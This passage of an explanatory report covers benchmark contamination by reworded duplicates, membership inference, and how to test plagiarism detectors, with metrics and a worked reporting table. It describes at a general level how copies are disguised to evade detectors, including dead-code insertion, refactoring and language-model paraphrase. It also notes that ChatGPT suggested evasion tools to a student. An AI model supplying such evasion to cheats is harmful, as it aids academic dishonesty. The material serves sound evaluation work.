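| Full procedure for Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Full procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 0.8, plus 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These methods compare strings of characters or words, so they miss rewording just as shingles do.

The MBPP figure is less alarming than it seems, because the definition of a duplicate includes training items that pose a more general problem. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a student who had practised such exercises before an exam wouldn't be cheating.

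Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether AI-generated duplicates of benchmark questions distort scores by training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88%, roughly the same gain as from exact copies, and it rose just as much on the other half of the questions. Training on material that was only similar had little effect. Accuracy on a related test stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned the style of MuSR rather than how to reason better. This evidence is weak, however, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the related test.

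The effect varied between benchmarks. Semantic duplicates barely raised accuracy on a set of logic puzzles, and one heavily altered version lowered it. Duplicates of MBPP questions also raised accuracy on another programming test, from 55% to 67%, so the model may have learned something more general in that case.

In a more realistic experiment, the 10,000 training examples included four semantic duplicates of each question in one half of the MuSR test. Three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half than they did when trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of this difference arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

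The researchers think the contamination they found was probably accidental, though they can't tell anyone's intentions from their search. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of one benchmark's questions in Olmo 3's training data, a mistake its developers have since fixed. But the experiments show that a dishonest developer could gain about as much on some tests from disguised questions as from exact copies, with much less risk that an overlap check would find them.

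### Audits without access to the training data

Most developers don't publish their training data, so an outside auditor has to infer from a model's behaviour what it was trained on. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a test based on the order of a benchmark's questions. That order is usually arbitrary, so a model that predicts the published order better than shuffled versions has probably been trained on the published file. The test can detect memorisation of the file, but it would probably miss questions that someone had reworded and shuffled. Memorisation doesn't always raise a model's score, because the model can store a test item without using it to answer the question.

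Another method, membership inference, tests whether a specific record was in the training data. A publisher might use it in a copyright dispute to argue that a developer had trained a model on a certain article. The auditor usually sets the test's threshold using models trained without the article or anything like it. But news articles often appear on many sites in slightly different versions, so the test may be positive because the model was trained on one of those instead.

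Liu and colleagues obtained the high error rates mentioned earlier, for news articles that survived a duplicate check, by training models with and without an article, and with and without its near-duplicates. Without that duplicate check, and with the test set to a false-positive rate of 1%, it was wrong about 99.7% of absent articles that had a near-duplicate in the training data. The overall error rate depends on how common near-duplicates are:

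false-positive rate = (1 − π) · P₀ + π · P₁

Here π is the share of absent articles that have a near-duplicate in the training data, P₀ is the error rate for articles without one, and P₁ is the rate for articles with one. If only 10% of absent articles have a near-duplicate, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%.

Without near-duplicates, a positive result was about 62 times as likely for an article in the training data as for one outside it. With near-duplicates, it was about equally likely for both, so it didn't indicate whether the model had trained on that exact article. The researchers found a similar problem in Wikipedia text, where near-duplicates raised the false-positive rate from 1.4% to 81%. No one had tried to fool the test in either experiment.

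The errors came mostly from shared wording. When the related articles were paraphrases that shared little wording, the false-positive rate was 10%, against a target of 5%. This suggests that membership inference, like overlap checks, would often miss a developer who deliberately trained on paraphrases, though heavier training on paraphrases had a larger effect.

An auditor who knows that near-duplicates were in the training data can adjust for them. In the Wikipedia experiment, the adjusted test still detected almost perfectly whether the exact passage was there too. Outsiders rarely know about the near-duplicates, but they can usually establish that a model trained on some version of an article, which the tests detected reliably. That may be enough to show that a developer used a news story, but not which site's copy it used or whether it did so knowingly.

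## How to test a detector against manipulation

Many of the detectors described so far did well in one test and badly in another, usually because the second test included a change that the first did not. Cheers and colleagues distinguish two qualities that a test has to measure together, robustness and accuracy. A detector is robust if disguising a copy doesn't lower its similarity score, and accurate if copies score high while unrelated pairs score low. A detector that gave every pair 100% would be perfectly robust but couldn't tell copies from unrelated pairs.

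### Decide what the attacker can do

Before testing, the tester should write down the attacker's goal, access, query budget and permitted edits, because each can change the result. For example, the image hash PDQ looked secure against attacks using 5,000 queries but weak against attacks using eight million.

Evasion and false matches need separate tests. To test evasion, the tester disguises copies and counts how many the detector misses. To test false matches, the tester alters innocent items to try to make them match a chosen target, then counts how many do. A detector can pass one test and fail the other, since making it more tolerant of edits can also make false matches easier to create.

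*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which describes attacks on seven defences for neural networks, warns against assuming an unrealistically weak attacker and recommends one who at least knows the model's design and training method and can query it. The equivalent attacker for a plagiarism detector knows how it divides up a submission and how long a match must be, and can run it. Every student has that access to JPlag. Students have much less access to a commercial service whose workings are secret, so it is worth running a second test that limits the attacker to what a student could realistically know and do. The difference between the two results shows how much the detector depends on secrecy.

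The tester should permit any edit that preserves what the submission must do, such as pass the assignment's tests or make the essay's argument. A list of allowed edits is riskier because it tends to contain the edits the detector's designers had already considered.

### Find submissions with known origins

The test needs pairs known to be copies and pairs known to be independent, and both are scarce. Cheers and colleagues report that only three of 17 earlier evaluations of code detectors supplied their data. Ten supplied none, typically because the data contained students' work.

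A collection built with the help of a detector can leave out the copies that detector misses. Ebrahim and Joy report that ConPlag, a public collection of 911 pairs of contest programs, was built by filtering 4,695 submissions with existing tools and then labelling pairs by hand. A copy disguised well enough to escape those tools was unlikely to be among the labelled pairs.

Sağlam and Schmid used existing labels, JPlag and human inspection to remove known plagiarism from their student programs. Any well-disguised copy that remained would count as unrelated work, so a better detector that found it would be marked as raising a false alarm.

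The surest way to get copies of known origin is to make them. Maisch and colleagues gave students a program to disguise and compared the results with ten programs that teaching assistants had written independently. They also chose an assignment with many possible solutions. If all correct solutions look alike, copies won't stand out, however good the detector is.

Someone outside the project should also check the collection. After Greiner-Petter and colleagues published the results of the 2026 PAN contest, Ziqian Zhang reported that their second, unselected set contained invalid queries. The organisers had to correct the results for that set.

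### Check that the altered copies still work

Testers should run the same tests on a disguised program as on an honestly written one, because they can't rely on the person who disguised it to know whether it works. In the study by Maisch and colleagues, 31 participants rated their own program's correctness, and 12 were wrong by more than 40 percentage points, six too high and six too low.

Essays are harder to check. The smallest model in the 2025 PAN contest, Mistral 7B, often added explanations, invented facts or got stuck repeating itself. Almost every system detected its paragraphs more easily than those from the larger models, and Greiner-Petter and colleagues suggest this was because it paraphrased less well. A collection full of such text would make a detector look better than it is. People should therefore read a sample to check that the rewritten passages keep the source's claims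 and that a teacher would accept the prose.

The tester should report failed copies separately instead of dropping them. If 100 attempts produce 60 working copies and 15 of those escape detection, the evasion rate is 25% among working copies and 15% among all attempts. The 25% rate measures the detector, while the 15% rate is closer to a cheat's chance of success.

### Include attacks that the designers did not prepare for

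Maisch and colleagues point out that researchers often test a defence on copies made by the kind of attack it was built to stop. Nocte's best results, for instance, came against the kinds of refactoring it has rules to undo. To avoid this, the tester can hold back at least one attack until the designers have finalised all the settings.

Even a new attack isn't enough if it ignores how the defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing neural networks, argues that tests without adaptive attackers, who tailor their attacks to the defence, are "of very limited utility". Existing attacks and their default settings suit existing defences, so they may fail against a new defence for reasons largely unrelated to its strength.

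*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) demonstrates a better way to test, using 13 published defences. The researchers looked for possible weaknesses in each defence, first by reading its paper and then by studying its source code. They used what they found to design an attack for that defence. In a plagiarism detector that rejoins broken matches, one likely weakness is the limit on how large a gap it will ignore, so the test should include copies with gaps beyond that limit.

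In Sağlam and Schmid's experiments, dead code inserted without regard to their two defences left the C++ copies about 74% similar to their originals. When the attacking software could test its changes against the defended detector, it reduced the similarity to 25%, but the programs became much larger.

### Test the stages together

Adding a stage that looks like an improvement can make a detector worse. In the 2026 PAN contest, team ENGsTF's search put 64.8% of the true sources among its first ten results. When the team re-ranked the results with a neural network that compares texts more closely, the figure fell to 56.5%. The sources were in the first 100 results almost as often as before, so the new stage had mostly pushed them down the list. Blending the old and new scores raised the figure to 67.1%.

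The 2025 contest gave every system both documents, so it did not test the search for sources. If a search finds 80% of the sources and the comparison then detects 90% of the copies from those sources, the whole detector finds only 72%.

Human reviewers need testing too. The tester can give them disguised copies mixed with honest pairs that have similar detector scores, without revealing which are which. The tester should then report which copies the reviewers confirm, which honest pairs they mistake for plagiarism, and how long they take.

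*The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (Dickey, 2025) reports that instructors often pursue only the most obvious cases and ignore those with plausible deniability, so disguising copied code can work even when the detector flags it. Dickey, who taught a competitive programming course at Purdue University for seven semesters, recommends short interviews in which students explain their code, describe how they fixed bugs and reproduce key parts. An interview can expose a student who doesn't understand a program written by a language model, even if the detector finds no match for it.

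Dickey's evidence for interviews comes mainly from teaching experience, and a nervous student may struggle to explain honest work. A test of interviews should therefore include students known to have written their own programs.

### How students disguise copies

The study by Maisch and colleagues is useful for judging whether a test is realistic, because its 26 participants logged the changes they made. Renaming was the most common, with 62 of the 213 changes, although it has no effect on JPlag. But 16 of the 26 participants also reported changing the program's decision logic, the deepest level on the researchers' scale.

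At least 15 of the 26 participants used language models, including six of the 12 who were free to choose any method. Their requests ranged from replacing particular conditions to "change everything". No one mentioned an automatic tool such as Mossad in the logs, although ChatGPT suggested some tools of that kind when one student asked for effective strategies.

These copies were much easier to detect than the ones in most laboratory tests. With ordinary JPlag, their median similarity to the original was at least 70% at both universities, compared with 20% or less for copies with automatically inserted dead code. A test that uses only automatic attacks therefore exaggerates the threat from a typical beginner, while one that uses only beginners' copies doesn't account for students who download a tool.

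A good test collection should contain both automatic and human-made copies, and evaluators should report the results for each separately. Software can supply the automatic copies because, as Maisch and colleagues note, such tools behave much the same whoever runs them. Human copies are harder to imitate because students mix renaming, their own edits and several requests to a language model, whereas laboratory tests usually apply one attack at a time. Some students also stop disguising their copies too early. Of the 31 who rated their confidence in handing in the copy, eight had produced programs much more similar to the original than their confidence implied.

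The study is too small to establish how often students succeed. One of the 35 copies both worked and had a low similarity score, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 15%. The rate could also rise as language models improve. The researchers designed the study to be repeatable, so a department could rerun it with its own assignments and the models its students currently use.

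### The case against a fixed threshold

Many researchers evaluate a detector by choosing a threshold, such as 50% similarity, and counting every copy above it as detected. Sağlam and Schmid call this approach fundamentally flawed. Scores vary so much between assignments that no threshold suits all of them, and researchers who choose one after seeing the results can favour their own detector. The number of detected copies also doesn't show whether those copies scored far above pairs of unrelated submissions or only just above them.

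Their own data supports the first point. With a threshold of 25%, ordinary JPlag would detect at least three quarters of the refactored copies of the board game but miss at least three quarters of the refactored copies of the tic-tac-toe program. With a threshold of 10%, it would detect nearly three quarters of the tic-tac-toe copies but also flag more than half of the unrelated board-game pairs.

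They prefer to measure how far apart the two sets of scores are:

median gap = median of copied pairs − median of unrelated pairs

interquartile gap = lower quartile of copied pairs − upper quartile of unrelated pairs

The median was 13.9% for the refactored tic-tac-toe copies and 6.1% for the unrelated pairs, a gap of 7.8 percentage points. The lower quartile of the copies was 9.5% and the upper quartile of the unrelated pairs was 10.0%, so the interquartile gap was −0.5 points, meaning the middle halves of the two sets overlapped slightly. Rejoining broken matches raised the interquartile gap to 4.5 points. For the student copies in Maisch and colleagues' study, the gap was 51.5 points at the German university and 35.3 at the Swedish one.

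A positive interquartile gap means that at least three quarters of the copies score higher than at least three quarters of the unrelated pairs. It gives no information about the highest-scoring quarter of unrelated pairs, which are the most likely to produce false accusations. For the tic-tac-toe assignment, that quarter contains more than 47,000 pairs.

### Did the defence change the scores?

Sağlam and Schmid use two further statistics to compare a defended detector with the ordinary one on the same pairs. The first is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test:

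1. Subtract each pair's old score from its new one.
2. Rank the changes by size, ignoring whether they are increases or decreases.
3. Add up the ranks of the increases.

If the defence has no effect, increases and decreases should have similar rank totals. In one assignment, removing dead code raised the scores of all 27 disguised copies, so the rank total for increases was the highest possible, 1 + 2 + … + 27 = 378. The researchers calculated that a total this high would occur by chance only about three times in a million.

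With enough pairs, however, the test detects changes too small to matter. The same defence produced a very small but highly statistically significant increase in scores among 188,805 unrelated tic-tac-toe pairs. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but each program appears in hundreds of them, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

The second statistic, Cliff's delta, measures the size of the effect:

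δ = P(new score is higher) − P(new score is lower)

Cliff's delta (δ) compares every new score with every old one. If the new scores are 30, 40 and 50 and the old ones are 10, 20 and 35, the new score is higher in eight of nine comparisons and lower in one, so δ is (8 − 1)/9, or 0.78. Sağlam and Schmid treat values below 0.147 as negligible and values of at least 0.7 as very large. The tiny tic-tac-toe increase had a δ of 0.009. These categories come from general statistics, so an effect labelled small could still add many false flags in a large class.

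Neither statistic compares copies with honest work. Ebrahim and Joy's measure of how often a copied pair outscores an unrelated one, called AUROC, does so without needing a threshold. They also calculate average precision:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

Here Rₙ is the share of copies found by the nth position in the ranked list, and Pₙ is the share of pairs up to that position that are copies. If a list contains two copies, in first and fourth place, AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75.

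Average precision depends heavily on the share of pairs that are plagiarised. In IRPlag, a collection of introductory exercises that Ebrahim and Joy used, 365 of the 460 pairs are plagiarised, so even a random ranking would score about 0.79. The same ranking method would score close to zero in a real class, where nearly all pairs are unrelated.

Researchers comparing detectors should prepare the input the same way for each one. Ebrahim and Joy found that Dolos ranked pairs best overall when the other measures received raw code. When they first removed comments, blank space and import statements, CrystalBLEU, a measure that ignores very common code sequences, did better than Dolos.

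### Choosing a threshold before seeing the results

A teacher still has to decide which pairs to inspect, so a detector in use needs a threshold or some other cutoff. To avoid the bias that Sağlam and Schmid describe, the tester can fix an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and use a separate set of honest submissions to find the threshold that keeps each detector within that rate. The tester then compares how many disguised copies each detector finds.

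In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) set a limit, which they call a policy cap, on the share of human-written passages that a detector could wrongly flag. They then measured how much AI-written text each detector missed under that cap. The same method works for any detector that gives a score. With a cap of 0.01%, the detector Pangram missed only about 1% of the text from most of the models tested. Two commercial competitors did badly at that cap but much better at a cap of 1%.

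The 0.01% figure is less precise than it looks because the study had only 1,992 human-written passages. A single false alarm would be 0.05% of them, so a detector could meet the cap only by raising none. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.15%, 15 times the cap. The results for caps of 0.5% and 1% are more reliable.

A threshold chosen on one assignment may not suit another, as the board game and tic-tac-toe scores show. The best basis for a threshold is honest work on the same assignment from an earlier year. If none exists, the tester can take as many pairs as staff have time to review and count the copiers among them. Sağlam and Schmid did something similar with the 50 programs written by GPT-4. Finding all 50 took 711 pairs, more than four times as many as finding the first 45.

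### A low false-alarm rate can still mean many flags

A class of 500 students produces 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. If almost all are unrelated and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the detector will produce about 125 false flags. Suppose the class has 20 copied pairs and the detector finds 16. Then only 16 of the 141 flags, or 11%, are correct. At ten minutes per flag, staff would spend 23.5 hours reviewing them, or about 88 minutes for each copied pair found.

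False flags can also affect a large share of the class, because each student appears in 499 pairs. If the 125 false flags fell at random, they would involve just under 200 students. In practice they would probably involve fewer, because some students, such as those whose programs follow the most common approach, would be flagged repeatedly.

Courses with many small assignments have the same problem even if the class is small. Dickey describes classes of about 100 students who solve about 40 problems in a semester. Comparing every pair of students on each problem takes about 198,000 comparisons, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 198 false flags each semester.

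Keeping false alarms below ten in the class of 500 would require a false-alarm rate below 0.008%. Even with no false alarms in the test, the tester would need about 37,000 independent pairs of unrelated programs to show this with 95% confidence. About 275 honest programs would produce that many pairs, but the pairs would not be independent because they share programs, so a careful tester would want more programs.

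### Measures for passages, sources and groups

PAN has long judged detectors that mark copied passages by PlagDet, which lowers a detector's score if it reports one case in many pieces:

PlagDet = F1 / log₂(1 + granularity)

F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Granularity is the average number of times the detector reports each copied passage it finds, so 1 is ideal. The 2025 entry from team chi-zi-zhi-xin-dui had a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.38 and a granularity of 1.21, with precision and recall weighted by passage length. Its F1 is therefore 0.485, and dividing that by log₂(1 + 1.21), or 1.144, gives the published PlagDet of 0.42.

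PlagDet can severely penalize a detector for reporting the same case several times. On PAN's older data, the Linq baseline had an F1 of about 0.55 but reported each case about eight times, which cut its PlagDet to 0.17. That drop may greatly overstate how much a teacher would mind seeing one real case in eight pieces. Bevendorff and colleagues also argue that exact passage boundaries mean less when a language model has heavily rewritten the text.

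PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection*, the contest's web page, lists a different overall score for the same entry, 0.44, which is the average of six figures (precision, recall and PlagDet, each calculated in two ways). This average can overstate the performance of a detector that makes few mistakes because it finds very little. Team jrluo, for example, found about a tenth of the copied passages and had a PlagDet of at most 0.16, but its overall score was 0.26.

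For a detector that searches for sources, the basic measure is recall, the share of true sources found among the results that the next stage will examine. Mean reciprocal rank depends only on the first true source in the list, which scores 1 in first place, 1/2 in second, and so on. BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.83 on the selected PAN papers in 2026, although its first ten results contained only 58% of the sources. Finding one source may be enough to start an investigation, but a reviewer who needs to know everything the author copied should look at recall.

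To test grouping, the tester can place hostile items where they do the most damage, then divide the number of pairs whose grouping changed by the number of items added. For example, if three added items merge two groups of ten, they put 100 new pairs in the same group, or about 33 per added item. The tester should also report how many separate accounts the attack needs.

### Costs to attackers and to honest people

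*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence isn't more robust merely because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Sağlam and Schmid do count extra attack time as a benefit, because a student gains nothing by disguising copied work if that takes longer than doing the assignment.

Both views are reasonable if the tester separates human work from computer time. Even Sağlam and Schmid's longest run, which took more than six hours, could be left unattended, so an hour of a student's own editing is a much better deterrent. The tester can judge that deterrent better by also measuring how long an honest solution takes.

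The burden on the attacker also includes queries and lost quality. For a program, quality includes its length, its test results and the mark it would get from a teacher who doesn't suspect copying. One of Sağlam and Schmid's disguised programs grew by 1,193%, which would be easy to notice.

The tester should also count the honest people whom the detector flags and how many remain under suspicion after review. Average results can hide the assignments where the detector wrongly flags the most people. Dickey cites a 2024 analysis by Hicks and colleagues in which Moss flagged 93% of the submissions for some very short problems, although there was no evidence of cheating.

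The honest group should also include people whose work is likely to be similar for legitimate reasons, such as students who planned a solution together and then wrote separate programs. Dickey says that many courses allow this, and finds that such programs almost never look copied unless the answers are short. Including these students lets a tester check that claim.

### What to report

The last column of this table describes an invented test of a detector for programming assignments.

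| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Goal, access, queries and permitted edits | Evade a match; has the detector; unlimited queries; program must pass all 30 tests |
| Honest work | Number of items and evidence of independence | 180 programs written under supervision, making 16,110 pairs |
| Working copies | Number for each kind of attack | Students: 31 of 40; existing tools: 52 of 60; adaptive attackers: 20 of 25 |
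| Threshold | False-alarm cap and the data used to set it | Cap of 0.05%, set on the previous year's programs |
| False alarms | Number and rate in the new test | 10 pairs, or 0.06% |
| Separation | Median and interquartile gaps | 41 and 18 points for student copies |
| Detection | Working copies flagged | Students: 27 of 31; tools: 44 of 52; adaptive attackers: 9 of 20 |
| Human review | Copies confirmed and honest pairs wrongly upheld | Students: 24; tools: 40; adaptive attackers: 7; honest pairs: 1 of 10 |
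| Search and grouping | Retrieval recall; pairs changed per added item | Not applicable, since the detector compares every pair and forms no groups |
| Attacker's cost | Human time, queries and lost quality | For adaptive attackers, 3 hours, 140 queries and 60% more code; an honest solution takes 6 hours |
| Harm to honest people | People flagged and time spent on review | 14 students; 12 minutes per pair |

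The detector flagged 87% of the working copies made by students, but after human review the course would catch only seven of the 20 made by adaptive attackers, or 35%. With so few copies, the true figure could be from about 15% to 59%. The adaptive attackers needed half as long as an honest student, so cheating would still save time.

The false-alarm rate slightly exceeded its cap, which can happen when a threshold is applied to new data. In a class of 500, a rate of 0.06% would produce about 77 false flags and more than 15 hours of extra review. If reviewers kept wrongly upholding one in ten false flags, about eight honest pairs would face a misconduct hearing. The department should improve its review before using this detector on a class that size.
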